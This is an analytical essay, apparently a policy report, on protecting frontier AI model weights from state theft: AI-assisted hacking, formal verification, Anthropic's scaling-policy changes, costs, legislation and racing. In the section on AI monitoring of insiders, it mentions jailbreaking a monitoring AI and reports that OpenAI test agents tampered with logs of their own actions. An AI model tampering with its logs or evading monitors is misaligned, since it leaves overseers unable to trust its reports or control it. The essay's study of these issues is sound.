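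The labs should have expected this progress. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that hacking ability was following a long-standing trend. (His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, has the same title as the talk by RAND's researchers.) He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% in a year. A year later the leading models scored about 80%, and soon afterwards Mythos scored 93%. We can't tell from the trend when a model will defeat a particular lab, but it gives the labs reason to plan for attackers much better than today's.

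### What attackers have done so far

Real-world attacks have been less impressive. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers take software written for authorised security testing and run it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one such tool, Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

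These agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once. But they exploit no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks good standard practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier.

A week later the agency sounded more alarmed. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that their risks had changed. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours.

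The two statements are consistent because they concern different models. The November attackers mostly had cheap tools, whereas AISI tested two of the strongest models with their safeguards off. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by about seven months, anyone will be able to download a comparable model by about April 2027, and nobody will be able to enforce safeguards on it. The reassuring part of the November finding may not hold much beyond that date.

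### The case that AI will make security easy

Many optimists argue first that AI can make software more secure. Defenders can use models to find flaws before attackers do, write and test the repairs, and translate old programs into languages that prevent common memory errors. A repaired flaw usually stays repaired, so if AI finds flaws faster than programmers add them, attackers will have fewer and fewer to use.

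Software vulnerabilities are clearly being found and fixed faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. We can't tell from that number how many remain. Schneier sets out to take an optimistic view in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, but even he says the effect on attackers and defenders depends on how the technology improves.

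Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research makes a different argument, about labour. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, an essay from 2024, deliberately leaves better code aside. Security teams already know of policies that would stop many dishonest insiders. They don't use them because the policies need too much human attention, or because the guards would themselves need guarding. But a lab whose models are valuable enough to attract the strongest attackers will, by definition, have powerful AI to do that work. Shlegeris suggests four uses for it:

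- An AI reads every command that an employee types. It blocks the very suspicious ones, alerts a colleague, and marks the slightly odd ones for later review.
- Employees give up the power to run risky commands and ask an administrator AI in plain English instead. A spy then can't craft a command whose harm is too subtle for a monitor to notice.
- An AI writes the long lists of rules that give each person and program only the access they need. SELinux, a set of Linux security tools, already allows this, but hardly anyone outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to set up.
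- An AI investigates suspicious events that human staff would never have time for.

The last of these would help with false alarms. In the earlier example of about 1,000 alerts a day, an AI that correctly dismissed 99% of the false ones would leave staff with about ten to check.

A spy might try to jailbreak, or trick, the monitoring AI. Shlegeris answers that spies inside a lab can't practise, because the lab can catch and fire them at the first attempt, even if the hundredth would have worked. This is a good argument about employees, but it is weaker for outside hackers using employees' stolen accounts, who don't risk a job or arrest in the same way and can come back with another account.

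The essay also assumes that the monitoring AI is trustworthy. In July, OpenAI's test agents tampered with the logs of their own actions, so a lab would be unwise to trust its most capable models as monitors. It may have to use weaker, better-understood models instead, and those may miss more.

Shlegeris is "very unsure" that these techniques would radically reduce computer security risk overall, but thinks it should be possible to drastically cut the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data. A reply to the LessWrong copy of the essay says that organisations first have to do the slow work of collecting logs for an AI to read. Many don't record which internet addresses their machines look up, because the logs are so large, and recording every file access can slow a machine badly. Employees can also get round a monitor that watches only one kind of command by using another. In 2024 Shlegeris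 wrote that labs were not planning such measures. Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal is now close to the first and last of them, and its central records are the kind of logging that the reply says is missing.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, which searching for flaws can't do. It is a mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification for every allowed input. The usual example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. At that rate, 435 lines of code per person-year, the Linux kernel, which now has about 40 million lines, would take about 92,000 person-years.

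AI is well suited to writing proofs because its mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, and the AI then tries again. Because of this check, nobody needs to trust the AI or read the proof.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported the largest demonstration so far, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components from which programmers build larger programs. The method went roughly like this:

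1. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which throw huge numbers of varied inputs at a library to see whether it crashes.
2. They converted each test automatically into a precise statement about every input up to 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no test could ever try them all.
3. They compiled the test and the library into instructions for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, and used a mathematical model of how that processor and Linux behave.
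4. Claude wrote a proof that the program would always finish normally. A proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected it.

When a library contained a bug, the statement was false and could not be proved, so Claude also had to find and fix bugs. It prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. The proofs totalled about 180 million lines.

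That is 900 times as many lines as the seL4 proof, but Claude proved something much narrower. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification. Claude's proofs rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, and only when the code is reached through 239 entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A library may have other entry points that no fuzz test covers.

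A program can also run without errors and still let the wrong person in. These flaws, called logic bugs, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). A proof about a library also wouldn't have stopped the accidental break-ins during AI companies' security tests last summer, because in most of them the models used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

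The restriction to RISC-V matters because most data centre servers use x86 or Arm processors, but other groups are already closing that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using AI agents to prove secrecy and authentication properties of a more important piece of software, the code behind the Signal messaging system, as it runs on Arm processors.

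A computer can check the Signal proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. But the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people must check for correctness. At 100 lines an hour, this would take one reviewer six and a half working weeks. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specification has now replaced proof as the bottleneck.

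In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, a company that works on verification, hopes that proofs can replace the race to patch vulnerabilities. That is a distant prospect for a whole lab, because nobody has a complete specification of how a lab's systems should behave. It looks more realistic for a few critical parts. For example, the device that enforces an upload limit has the simple job of never passing more than a set number of bytes a day. A lab could specify that in a page or two and have an AI prove that the device's software obeys it. The proof would still assume that the chip runs the software correctly.

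### What AI doesn't speed up

AI helps most with work that consists of reading and writing text and that a computer can check. Much of what a lab needs to defend itself against states doesn't fit this description.

| Part of the defence | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding flaws, writing repairs, rewriting old code, proofs | Deciding what the software should do; testing repairs on live systems |
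| Monitoring and access | Reading logs, investigating alerts, writing permissions | Installing the logging; getting staff to accept the limits |
| Chips | Checking designs for mistakes | Manufacturing, and replacing chips already in use |
| Buildings | Planning and paperwork | Construction and shielding |
| Staff vetting | Sorting and comparing records | Interviews, legal authority, access to government files |
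| Suppliers | Searching contracts and parts lists | Inspecting parts and finding trusted replacements |

The earlier estimate of a 75% risk of theft combines risks of 60% over the network, 20% through hardware and 22% through the people who approve transfers. If AI made the lab's software perfect and removed the network risk, the slower parts, hardware and people, would still leave a total risk of 38%. If AI monitoring also cut the insider risk to 10%, the total would be 28%, nearly twice the 15% in the middle of Greenblatt's target range. Most of the remaining risk would come from hardware, where AI helps least.

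On the same figures, a strict upload limit would hold up better than defences without one if AI helped attackers more than defenders. Without a limit, if the network risk rose from 60% to 80%, the total would rise from 75% to 88%. With a strict limit, the network risk starts at 5%, and even if AI doubled it, the total would rise only from 41% to 44%. A limit on the outgoing cable doesn't depend on the lab's servers being free of flaws, so better hacking weakens it less.

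### Why attackers can move first

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives the reasoning. An attack either works or it doesn't, and an AI agent learns well from such a clear signal. Defenders have no equivalent signal, because a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a bad repair can take down the system the defender is protecting. So a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

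This delay can leave defenders worse off even when AI speeds up both sides. If attackers need 30 days to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack, and a company needs 40 days to test and install the repair, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the company's to 20, the company is exposed for 19 days. To avoid exposure, it would have to cut those 20 days to about one, which is why the NCSC's advice to patch within hours is so demanding.

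The number of patches adds to the difficulty. A thousand kernel patches a month is about 33 a day. If each took an engineer an hour to assess, a lab would need four people for the kernel alone, though many of the patches would be for features the lab doesn't use. Gekker and colleagues note that the cost of fixes, and the work of distributing and integrating them, can delay or prevent their use.

Defenders can reduce the attackers' head start by getting new models first. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Rosen and Covino think such schemes help only if defenders also receive threat information in time to patch. They expect defenders to adapt more slowly than attackers unless governments support the defenders.

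Frontier labs are in a much better position than most defenders. They have the strongest models months before anyone else, plenty of computing power and staff who know how to use both. A lab can use an unreleased model to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own network before an attacker has anything comparable. A lead of several months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but not to replace a generation of chips. The lead also disappears if a state steals the unreleased model, because the state could then use it to attack that lab and everyone else.

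### When each side gains, and what can wait

Attackers gain most just after a new AI ability spreads, against organisations that patch slowly, run a lot of old software and don't act on alarms. They gain more if strong models without safeguards are easy to obtain. Defenders gain if they get the models first, control their own software and can install fixes within hours. They also gain over time, since each fix and each proof that code is correct removes something attackers could have used. A lab could therefore become easier to steal from in 2027 and harder to steal from a few years later, so the pessimists and the optimists could both be right.

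Waiting makes sense for work that AI will soon do much more cheaply. A lab that spent 20 person-years today proving a small kernel correct by hand would probably waste most of that effort. Rewriting old code line by line would probably be just as wasteful, unless the code protects something critical now.

Labs should start work on buildings, chips and vetting now, because better models won't shorten that work much and the models most worth stealing may arrive before it is finished. They should also start on what defensive AI will depend on, such as complete logs, simple internal networks, and a way to test and install repairs quickly. Chismon advises defenders to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and to judge each further step by how much it could break and whether they could undo it. Making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is still an unsolved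 problem, and Chismon warns organisations not to wait for it. Some protections, such as an upload limit and a short list of people who can approve transfers, need no advance in AI.

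## What strong security costs, and who will pay for it

A lab could install an upload limit and shorten its list of approvers now, yet OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly still at or just below SL3. In the exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, the commenter jbash said that organisations hear what would protect them and refuse to pay for it. If so, the obstacle is cost and incentives, and more research into defences would change little. This explanation is mostly right about existing measures but less convincing for SL5, because no one can yet reliably screen training data against sophisticated attackers or buy a secure weight module.

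### Why a lab would spend too little

Nevo argued that labs underinvest in security because outsiders bear most of the harm from a theft, while a lab that spends heavily alone falls behind its competitors. Brundage adds that a careless lab may never discover a theft, and that the public may not hear about it even if the lab does, so it is hard for anyone to penalise the company. Brundage thinks labs have weaker incentives to be secure than to be safe, at least to the standard they should aim for.

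Suppose a theft would do $100 billion of harm to other people, and would cost the lab $10 billion in lost business if it became public. If only 10% of thefts by states become public, as in the earlier example, the lab would lose an average of $1 billion per theft. A $1 billion security measure that lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points would then save the lab an average of $300 million and everyone else $30 billion, so buying it would leave the lab $700 million worse off.

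These figures are invented, and they leave out some private motives. A thief might compete with the lab whether or not the public hears of the theft, and some people at the labs care about the harm to others. But those motives would have to be very strong to close a gap of that size.

The expense of strong security is probably a smaller problem for labs than the delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimated that ASL-3 security, the standard it now uses, would take roughly 5 to 10% of employees. For a company of 4,000 people, that is 200 to 400 employees, who would cost $100 million to $200 million a year at $500,000 each. Google reportedly spent about that much on training Gemini Ultra. A large lab can afford this, but it may not be able to tolerate falling months behind.

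### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best test of whether a lab will accept that second cost. The first version, in September 2023, committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the link between stronger models and stronger security worked like this:

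1. Anthropic tested each notably more capable model against a set of capability thresholds.
2. A model needed ASL-3 security if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons, or do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely.
3. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress needed at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights from states.
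4. If Anthropic couldn't meet ASL-3 straight away, it could use a stopgap, such as keeping the weights on a small isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security caught up.

A footnote in the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI.

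Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard in the month it first applied it. Until then, the only insiders left out of the attackers the standard had to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 left out all sophisticated insiders, in Anthropic's broad sense of the term. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons in its changelog. A jailbreak would spread help with weapons to large numbers of people more easily than a theft would, and few employees were capable of stealing the model. This reasoning is fair for amateurs who want weapons, but it doesn't address the risk that a state recruits one of those few employees.

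Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (24 February 2026) made the larger change. Anthropic kept its commitment to ASL-3 but dropped its commitment to pause. It moved protection against states, at roughly SL4, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. For security beyond ASL-3, it now publishes a roadmap of goals, which it can change, and grades its own progress.

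### The reasons for the retreat

Anthropic (2026) wrote when announcing the new version that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left it with a weak case for persuading other companies or governments to act. Federal policy had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the higher levels alone, citing RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. It could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

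The RAND quotation doesn't fully support Anthropic's case, because RAND was writing in 2024 about SL5, and the standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation is closer to SL4. Anthropic's stronger argument is about cost.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes that argument bluntly in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He argues that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, so Anthropic would lose its position without making the world's models much safer.

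Karnofsky also thinks the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced the company to slow down, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but admits feeling the pressure.

The policy did improve security while its demands were manageable. Karnofsky credits it with a concerted effort across the company, more security staff and, above all, the limits on outgoing traffic. But this focus may have drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about the aim of ASL-3. Some thought it was supposed to stop a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had.

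So Anthropic did what it had promised when that took some staff and engineering effort, but changed the promise when keeping it would have slowed the company down. This is close to what jbash predicted, except that Anthropic openly says its plans fall short of what it recommends.

### What critics say

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the new policy stops Anthropic from releasing a model. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, but it decides whether its own argument is strong. Mowshowitz also worries that a company with no commitment to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

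Version 3.4 keeps some conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay a highly capable model until it can argue that the risk is contained. It will also delay if its competitors all have strong safeguards and it needs the time to match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely situation.

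Other critics say that Anthropic broke its word. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another writes that people had chosen careers because of it. A third points out that those defending the change stand to gain financially from Anthropic's success. Karnofsky replies that the policy was always meant to lead to regulation rather than to a pause by one company, and asks for specific examples of who promised what.

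Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a commitment it won't honour. They still think Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. This suggestion is practical for security because a spending floor requires no pause, and an auditor can check it without judging whether a defence would stop a spy service.

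### The trial of extreme security

Karnofsky's case rests on the claim that protection against the strongest states is incompatible with fast AI research. Nobody had measured this, but Anthropic has begun to test it.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its roadmap, records the company's original plan from February 2026 to simulate, at very small scale, how its main work would run under extreme security and how that would affect productivity. The simulation would include isolated networks, "green lines" for limited remote connections, and matching physical security. In April, Anthropic set a deadline of 15 May for a first phase, which would consist of an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

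On 5 May it postponed that deadline to 30 September so that the people involved could work on general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety in the short run. Early discussions had also led it to doubt that isolated networks were feasible in time.

The results came on 19 October. Anthropic reported that it had:

- built a prototype of its key workflows and infrastructure under extreme security practices
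- explored which of the systems it would have to change for isolated working would take longest
- run workloads in prototype environments to test how much productivity they would cost
- drawn up an inventory of the necessary controls and begun to put them into production

It had set aside the matching physical controls "in favor of other work", and the isolated environments it plans to set up soon are for inference.

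Anthropic considers the goal broadly achieved, but it has published no figure for lost productivity. The update also doesn't estimate the money or time required, although the first phase was supposed to produce such an estimate. Outsiders have learned that Anthropic could reproduce its main workflows in a restricted setting and found enough of the controls practical to start using them. That is mild evidence against the scepticism of May. The plan for isolated inference is further evidence, though inference is easier to isolate because a running model needs to send out little except answers. Anthropic has announced no similar plan for training or day-to-day research.

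A very small trial would also give a poor measure of how much security hinders researchers. If researchers' output typically varies by half the average, comparing ten people inside the secure environment with ten outside would estimate the slowdown with a typical error of about 22 percentage points, so a 15% loss could easily be missed. Cutting the error to 5 points would take 200 people in each group. Running workloads can measure how much slower computing jobs become, but it gives little information about the effect on researchers who can't install a tool, look something up or talk to colleagues who lack clearance. Leaving out physical security would also exclude some of the most irritating measures, such as escorts and searches at the door.

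### How much slowdown would be worth accepting

Even without measuring how much security slows research, we can estimate how much slowdown would be worth accepting. If security slows a lab's research by a fraction *s* for a year, the lab loses 12 × *s* months of progress. Suppose a theft would erase a lead of 7.5 months, the middle of Rosen and Covino's estimated range for the United States' lead over China, and that security lowers the chance of theft that year by 30 percentage points. The expected saving is 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25 months. On these assumptions, security is worth the slowdown if *s* is below 2.25 / 12, or about 19%.

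The answer depends heavily on what the thief would gain. The rows below use the two-month gap at which Banerjee thought theft would hardly be worthwhile, the current estimate of that gap, and the 13 months a state might gain by stealing a model six months before its release.

| Lead a theft would erase | Risk falls by 10 points | By 20 points | By 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2% | 3% | 5% |
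| 7.5 months | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| 13 months | 11% | 22% | 33% |

The order in which a lab adds its defences also matters. On the earlier figures, a strict upload limit alone would cut the yearly risk from 50% to 23%. That saves about two months, enough to justify a 17% slowdown, and for an internal model a limit should slow research by much less than that. Full isolation could then remove at most the remaining 23 points, so it would be worth adding only if it slowed research by less than about 14%. A year's pause would not be worth it, because the lab would lose 12 months, and even a certain theft would lose it only 7.5.

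This calculation counts only months of lead and assumes that the lead is worth having. It leaves out sabotage, theft by criminals and any catastrophe that a stolen model might cause, all of which would justify more security. If rivals follow the leader by distilling its models, slowing the leader also slows them, so the calculation overstates how much lead a slowdown would lose. However, a slowdown makes a lab lose ground to every competitor, whereas a theft gives the lead only to the thief, so an American lab may resist slowing down because it worries more about other American labs than about China.

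The biggest omission is that a thief can steal from another lab instead. If four labs have comparable models and each faces a separate operation with a 50% yearly risk of theft, the chance that at least one loses its model is 94%. If one lab cuts its risk to 20%, that chance falls only to 90%, which saves about 0.3 months and justifies a slowdown of just 2%. If all four do the same, the chance falls to 59%, which saves 2.6 months and justifies a slowdown of 22%. A state may not attack all four, but the comparison supports Anthropic's claim that it faces a collective action problem, which is an argument for common rules.

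### Sharing the cost

Shared research is the cheapest and least controversial remedy. Labs need many of the same things, such as safe interfaces to the weights and working methods for isolated networks, and five labs that develop them separately pay for the same work five times. Publishing the productivity results of Anthropic's trial would be a good start. Karnofsky observes that policymakers care a great deal about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require what companies already do. However, shared research can't compensate a lab for working more slowly.

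Government money could cover some of the work that no lab will do alone. Rosen and Covino want the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to run a small pilot with industry to test how feasible and expensive secure inference is. If the government published the findings, every lab could use them. Rosen and Covino also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, at least $84 million a year. That is less than half of what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, and far less than the tens of billions of dollars in Nevo's plan for government-built data centres.

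Threat intelligence addresses a different problem, which is that labs may not notice a theft. Rosen and Covino propose that the National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights, to help them detect attacks. A spy agency monitoring a foreign network may see files that the lab didn't know had been stolen. The scheme would be voluntary, and a lab that received a warning would still have to pay for its own response.

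Governments can also use their purchasing power to encourage better security. Rosen and Covino suggest accrediting the independent organisations that audit frontier developers, and say that accreditation could become a requirement for procurement. Government buyers could likewise require a given level of security. A secure lab would gain revenue, but only as much as the government spends. Suppose federal contracts bring in 5% of a lab's income and the security they require would slow the whole company by 10%. The lab would do better to turn the contracts down, or to build one well-protected site for government customers and leave its research network as it was. Either way, the unreleased research model, which most needs protection, might be no more secure.

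Of these remedies, only mandatory standards put the same burden on every domestic competitor. Labs would no longer have to fear losing to one another, though they could still fear losing to China. But regulators may require measures that become obsolete, or choose measures because inspectors can count them. Anthropic's experience with its own rules illustrates the risk, since the company concentrated on a few prominent controls and may have neglected ordinary ones. A sensible mandate would begin with measures already known to cost little, such as upload limits for internal models, and add the expensive ones after trials have shown how they affect research.

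### What Washington and the states have done

American governments have so far relied mostly on disclosure and voluntary cooperation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they secure unreleased model weights, but the law sets no minimum level of security. Developers must report a theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so they would not have to report that a foreign government had secretly copied a model if no one was hurt. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks.

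Laws that require companies to keep their promises may encourage them to promise less. Mowshowitz wonders whether this explains the soft wording of Anthropic's new policy. That is less likely because Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties. But another company could weaken its commitments for this reason.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST has since drafted voluntary guidance. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with agencies on national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department briefly required Anthropic to obtain an export licence, but the licence governed who could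 use two models, not how well Anthropic guarded the weights.

Congress has considered stronger measures. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, contains mandatory requirements, according to Mills. That same month, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a Senate negotiation over a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

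A duty of care could cover theft, since a company that leaves a dangerous model poorly guarded is arguably failing to take reasonable steps. How much security the duty required would depend on what "reasonable" means. If it means what similar companies do, labs at SL3 would comply as long as their peers were also at SL3. In an open letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked that the government set binding standards itself and require independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter also opposes trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones, but it does not propose a security level.

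Other bills address related problems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order would not stop a copy running on a foreign government's chips, so the power is much less useful if the weights have already leaked. Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, describes a bill that would have NIST write guidance against distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence. One of its sponsors said that it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. Guidance would help labs that already want to defend themselves, but it would not reduce what they pay to do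 so.

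## Whether better security would make the world safer

If labs could reach SL5 in time and somebody paid for it, most people who work on AI risk would welcome this, but a few doubt that it would make the world safer. They worry that secure weights would encourage racing, concentrate power, or push rival states from theft towards force. Others think that security is irrelevant if the model itself is dangerous.

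### Racing for a prize that nobody can steal

The racing objection is about incentives:

1. A company or state gains more from building a very powerful model first if nobody can steal it, and its rivals lose more.
2. The more it matters who comes first, the more money and risk competitors will accept to win.
3. Competitors in a hurry neglect safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely.
4. So better security makes a catastrophe more likely.

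Peter Jordan compares two extremes in a short online post. If anyone could steal any model as soon as a lab had trained it, training one would bring no profit or military advantage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best people at every kind of mental work, would then arrive only if some rich group funded it as philanthropy. If theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else, so the incentive to race would be huge.

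Jordan also noticed a problem with this reasoning. States could almost certainly steal from the leading labs, so investors should expect to lose the advantage they are paying for. Yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round while openly aiming to build AGI. One likely explanation is that investors worry mainly about other companies, since a foreign government that runs a stolen model in secret takes few of OpenAI's customers. If investors already ignore theft by states, preventing it won't make them invest much more.

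Governments care more about military advantage, so the objection is stronger for them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the other side does.

Now suppose the side that falls behind in this game might steal the winner's model, in which case both score 2. If the chance of theft is 75%, racing alone is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither side gains by breaking a truce. If security lowers the chance to 15%, racing alone is worth 3.7, and either side would gain by breaking the truce.

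This result depends on leaders thinking that racing is fairly safe for the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it isn't, because the winner also risks war and losing control of its own AI. In their final version of the game, mutual restraint is worth 5 to each side and racing alone is worth only 3, though they caution that only the order of the outcomes matters. A government that ranked the outcomes this way would keep to a truce even if its weights were perfectly secure.

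The main reply is that a secure lead gives the leader time to be careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its authors call rough, argues that preventing Chinese theft effectively widens the American lead and so probably reduces racing. For example, if theft has a 50% chance of erasing a 7.5-month lead, the expected lead is 3.75 months. The strict upload limit in the earlier example would reduce that chance to 23% and raise the expected lead to about 5.8 months. A country that wanted to stay two months ahead could then spend 3.8 months on safety checks instead of 1.75.

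Even if better security protects the US lead over China, American labs might not use that lead to slow down. A lab that is a few weeks ahead of another American lab can't slow down without falling behind it. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly for this reason. The side that is behind may also race harder once it can no longer rely on theft.

Racing is also already intense, even though security is weak. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Brundage warns that rapid development is driving labs to cut corners. Better security might somewhat intensify racing between states, but it would not create the problem. Nor would it bring the world close to Jordan's fully secure extreme, because rivals could still catch up through distillation.

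While this downside is uncertain, theft is fairly certain to do harm, because it adds users whom nobody chose and who can remove the model's safeguards. If each organisation running a dangerous model had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster with it, the overall risk would be 5% with one organisation and about 19% with four. Jordan deliberately left misuse out of the comparison and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

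### Power that outsiders can't see or share

Some critics worry more about a lab misusing its model than about someone stealing it. If a very capable model gives its owner power over everyone else, theft and leaks at least spread that power and reveal something about how the owner uses it. Strong security prevents theft and leaks, so it could make it easier for the owner to abuse that power.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case in which AI improves AI so quickly that the first project to build AGI determines what happens to the world next. That project might give up this power, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but only if it chose to. If others could steal the model, the project would not fully control whether it kept that power.

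Security also gives governments a reason to merge labs. In the earlier example of four labs that each meet the 85% target, the chance that none loses a model is about 52%. A single project with the same defences would have an 85% chance of keeping its weights. Forethought's 2024 note adds that a single project could draw on the government's security expertise.

The note also explains why the benefit may be smaller. A merged project would be a more attractive target, so attacks might start earlier and be more serious. If it faced two independent top-priority operations instead of one, its chance of keeping the weights would fall from 85% to 72%. It might also grow so large that it had more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs did.

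Forethought's best guess is that merging Western AGI projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, and someone could more easily give the model a secret loyalty without being caught. The public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, and the project would be less independent of the government. Forethought stresses that its conclusion is very uncertain. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise suggests that having several projects could ease much of the worry about concentrated power.

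These are good arguments against a monopoly, but theft is a poor remedy for one. A foreign spy service that copies a model gains power for itself, and it has little reason to tell the public what the lab was doing. Labs can also let millions of people use a model while letting almost nobody copy it. Forethought suggests that even a single project could allow many companies to adapt its models and sell access to them. However, the project's leaders could abandon that policy more easily than they could escape real competitors. If the government helped several labs become secure, it would also have less reason to merge them.

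Secrecy is a harder problem, because vetting, need-to-know restrictions and confidentiality rules obstruct employees who want to report wrongdoing as well as spies. Some controls can benefit the public, however. If two people must approve every change to a model and nobody can edit the records, executives will find it harder to tamper with the model in secret. But this works only if someone the executives can't dismiss can read the records. A law that required strong security could require this outside access too.

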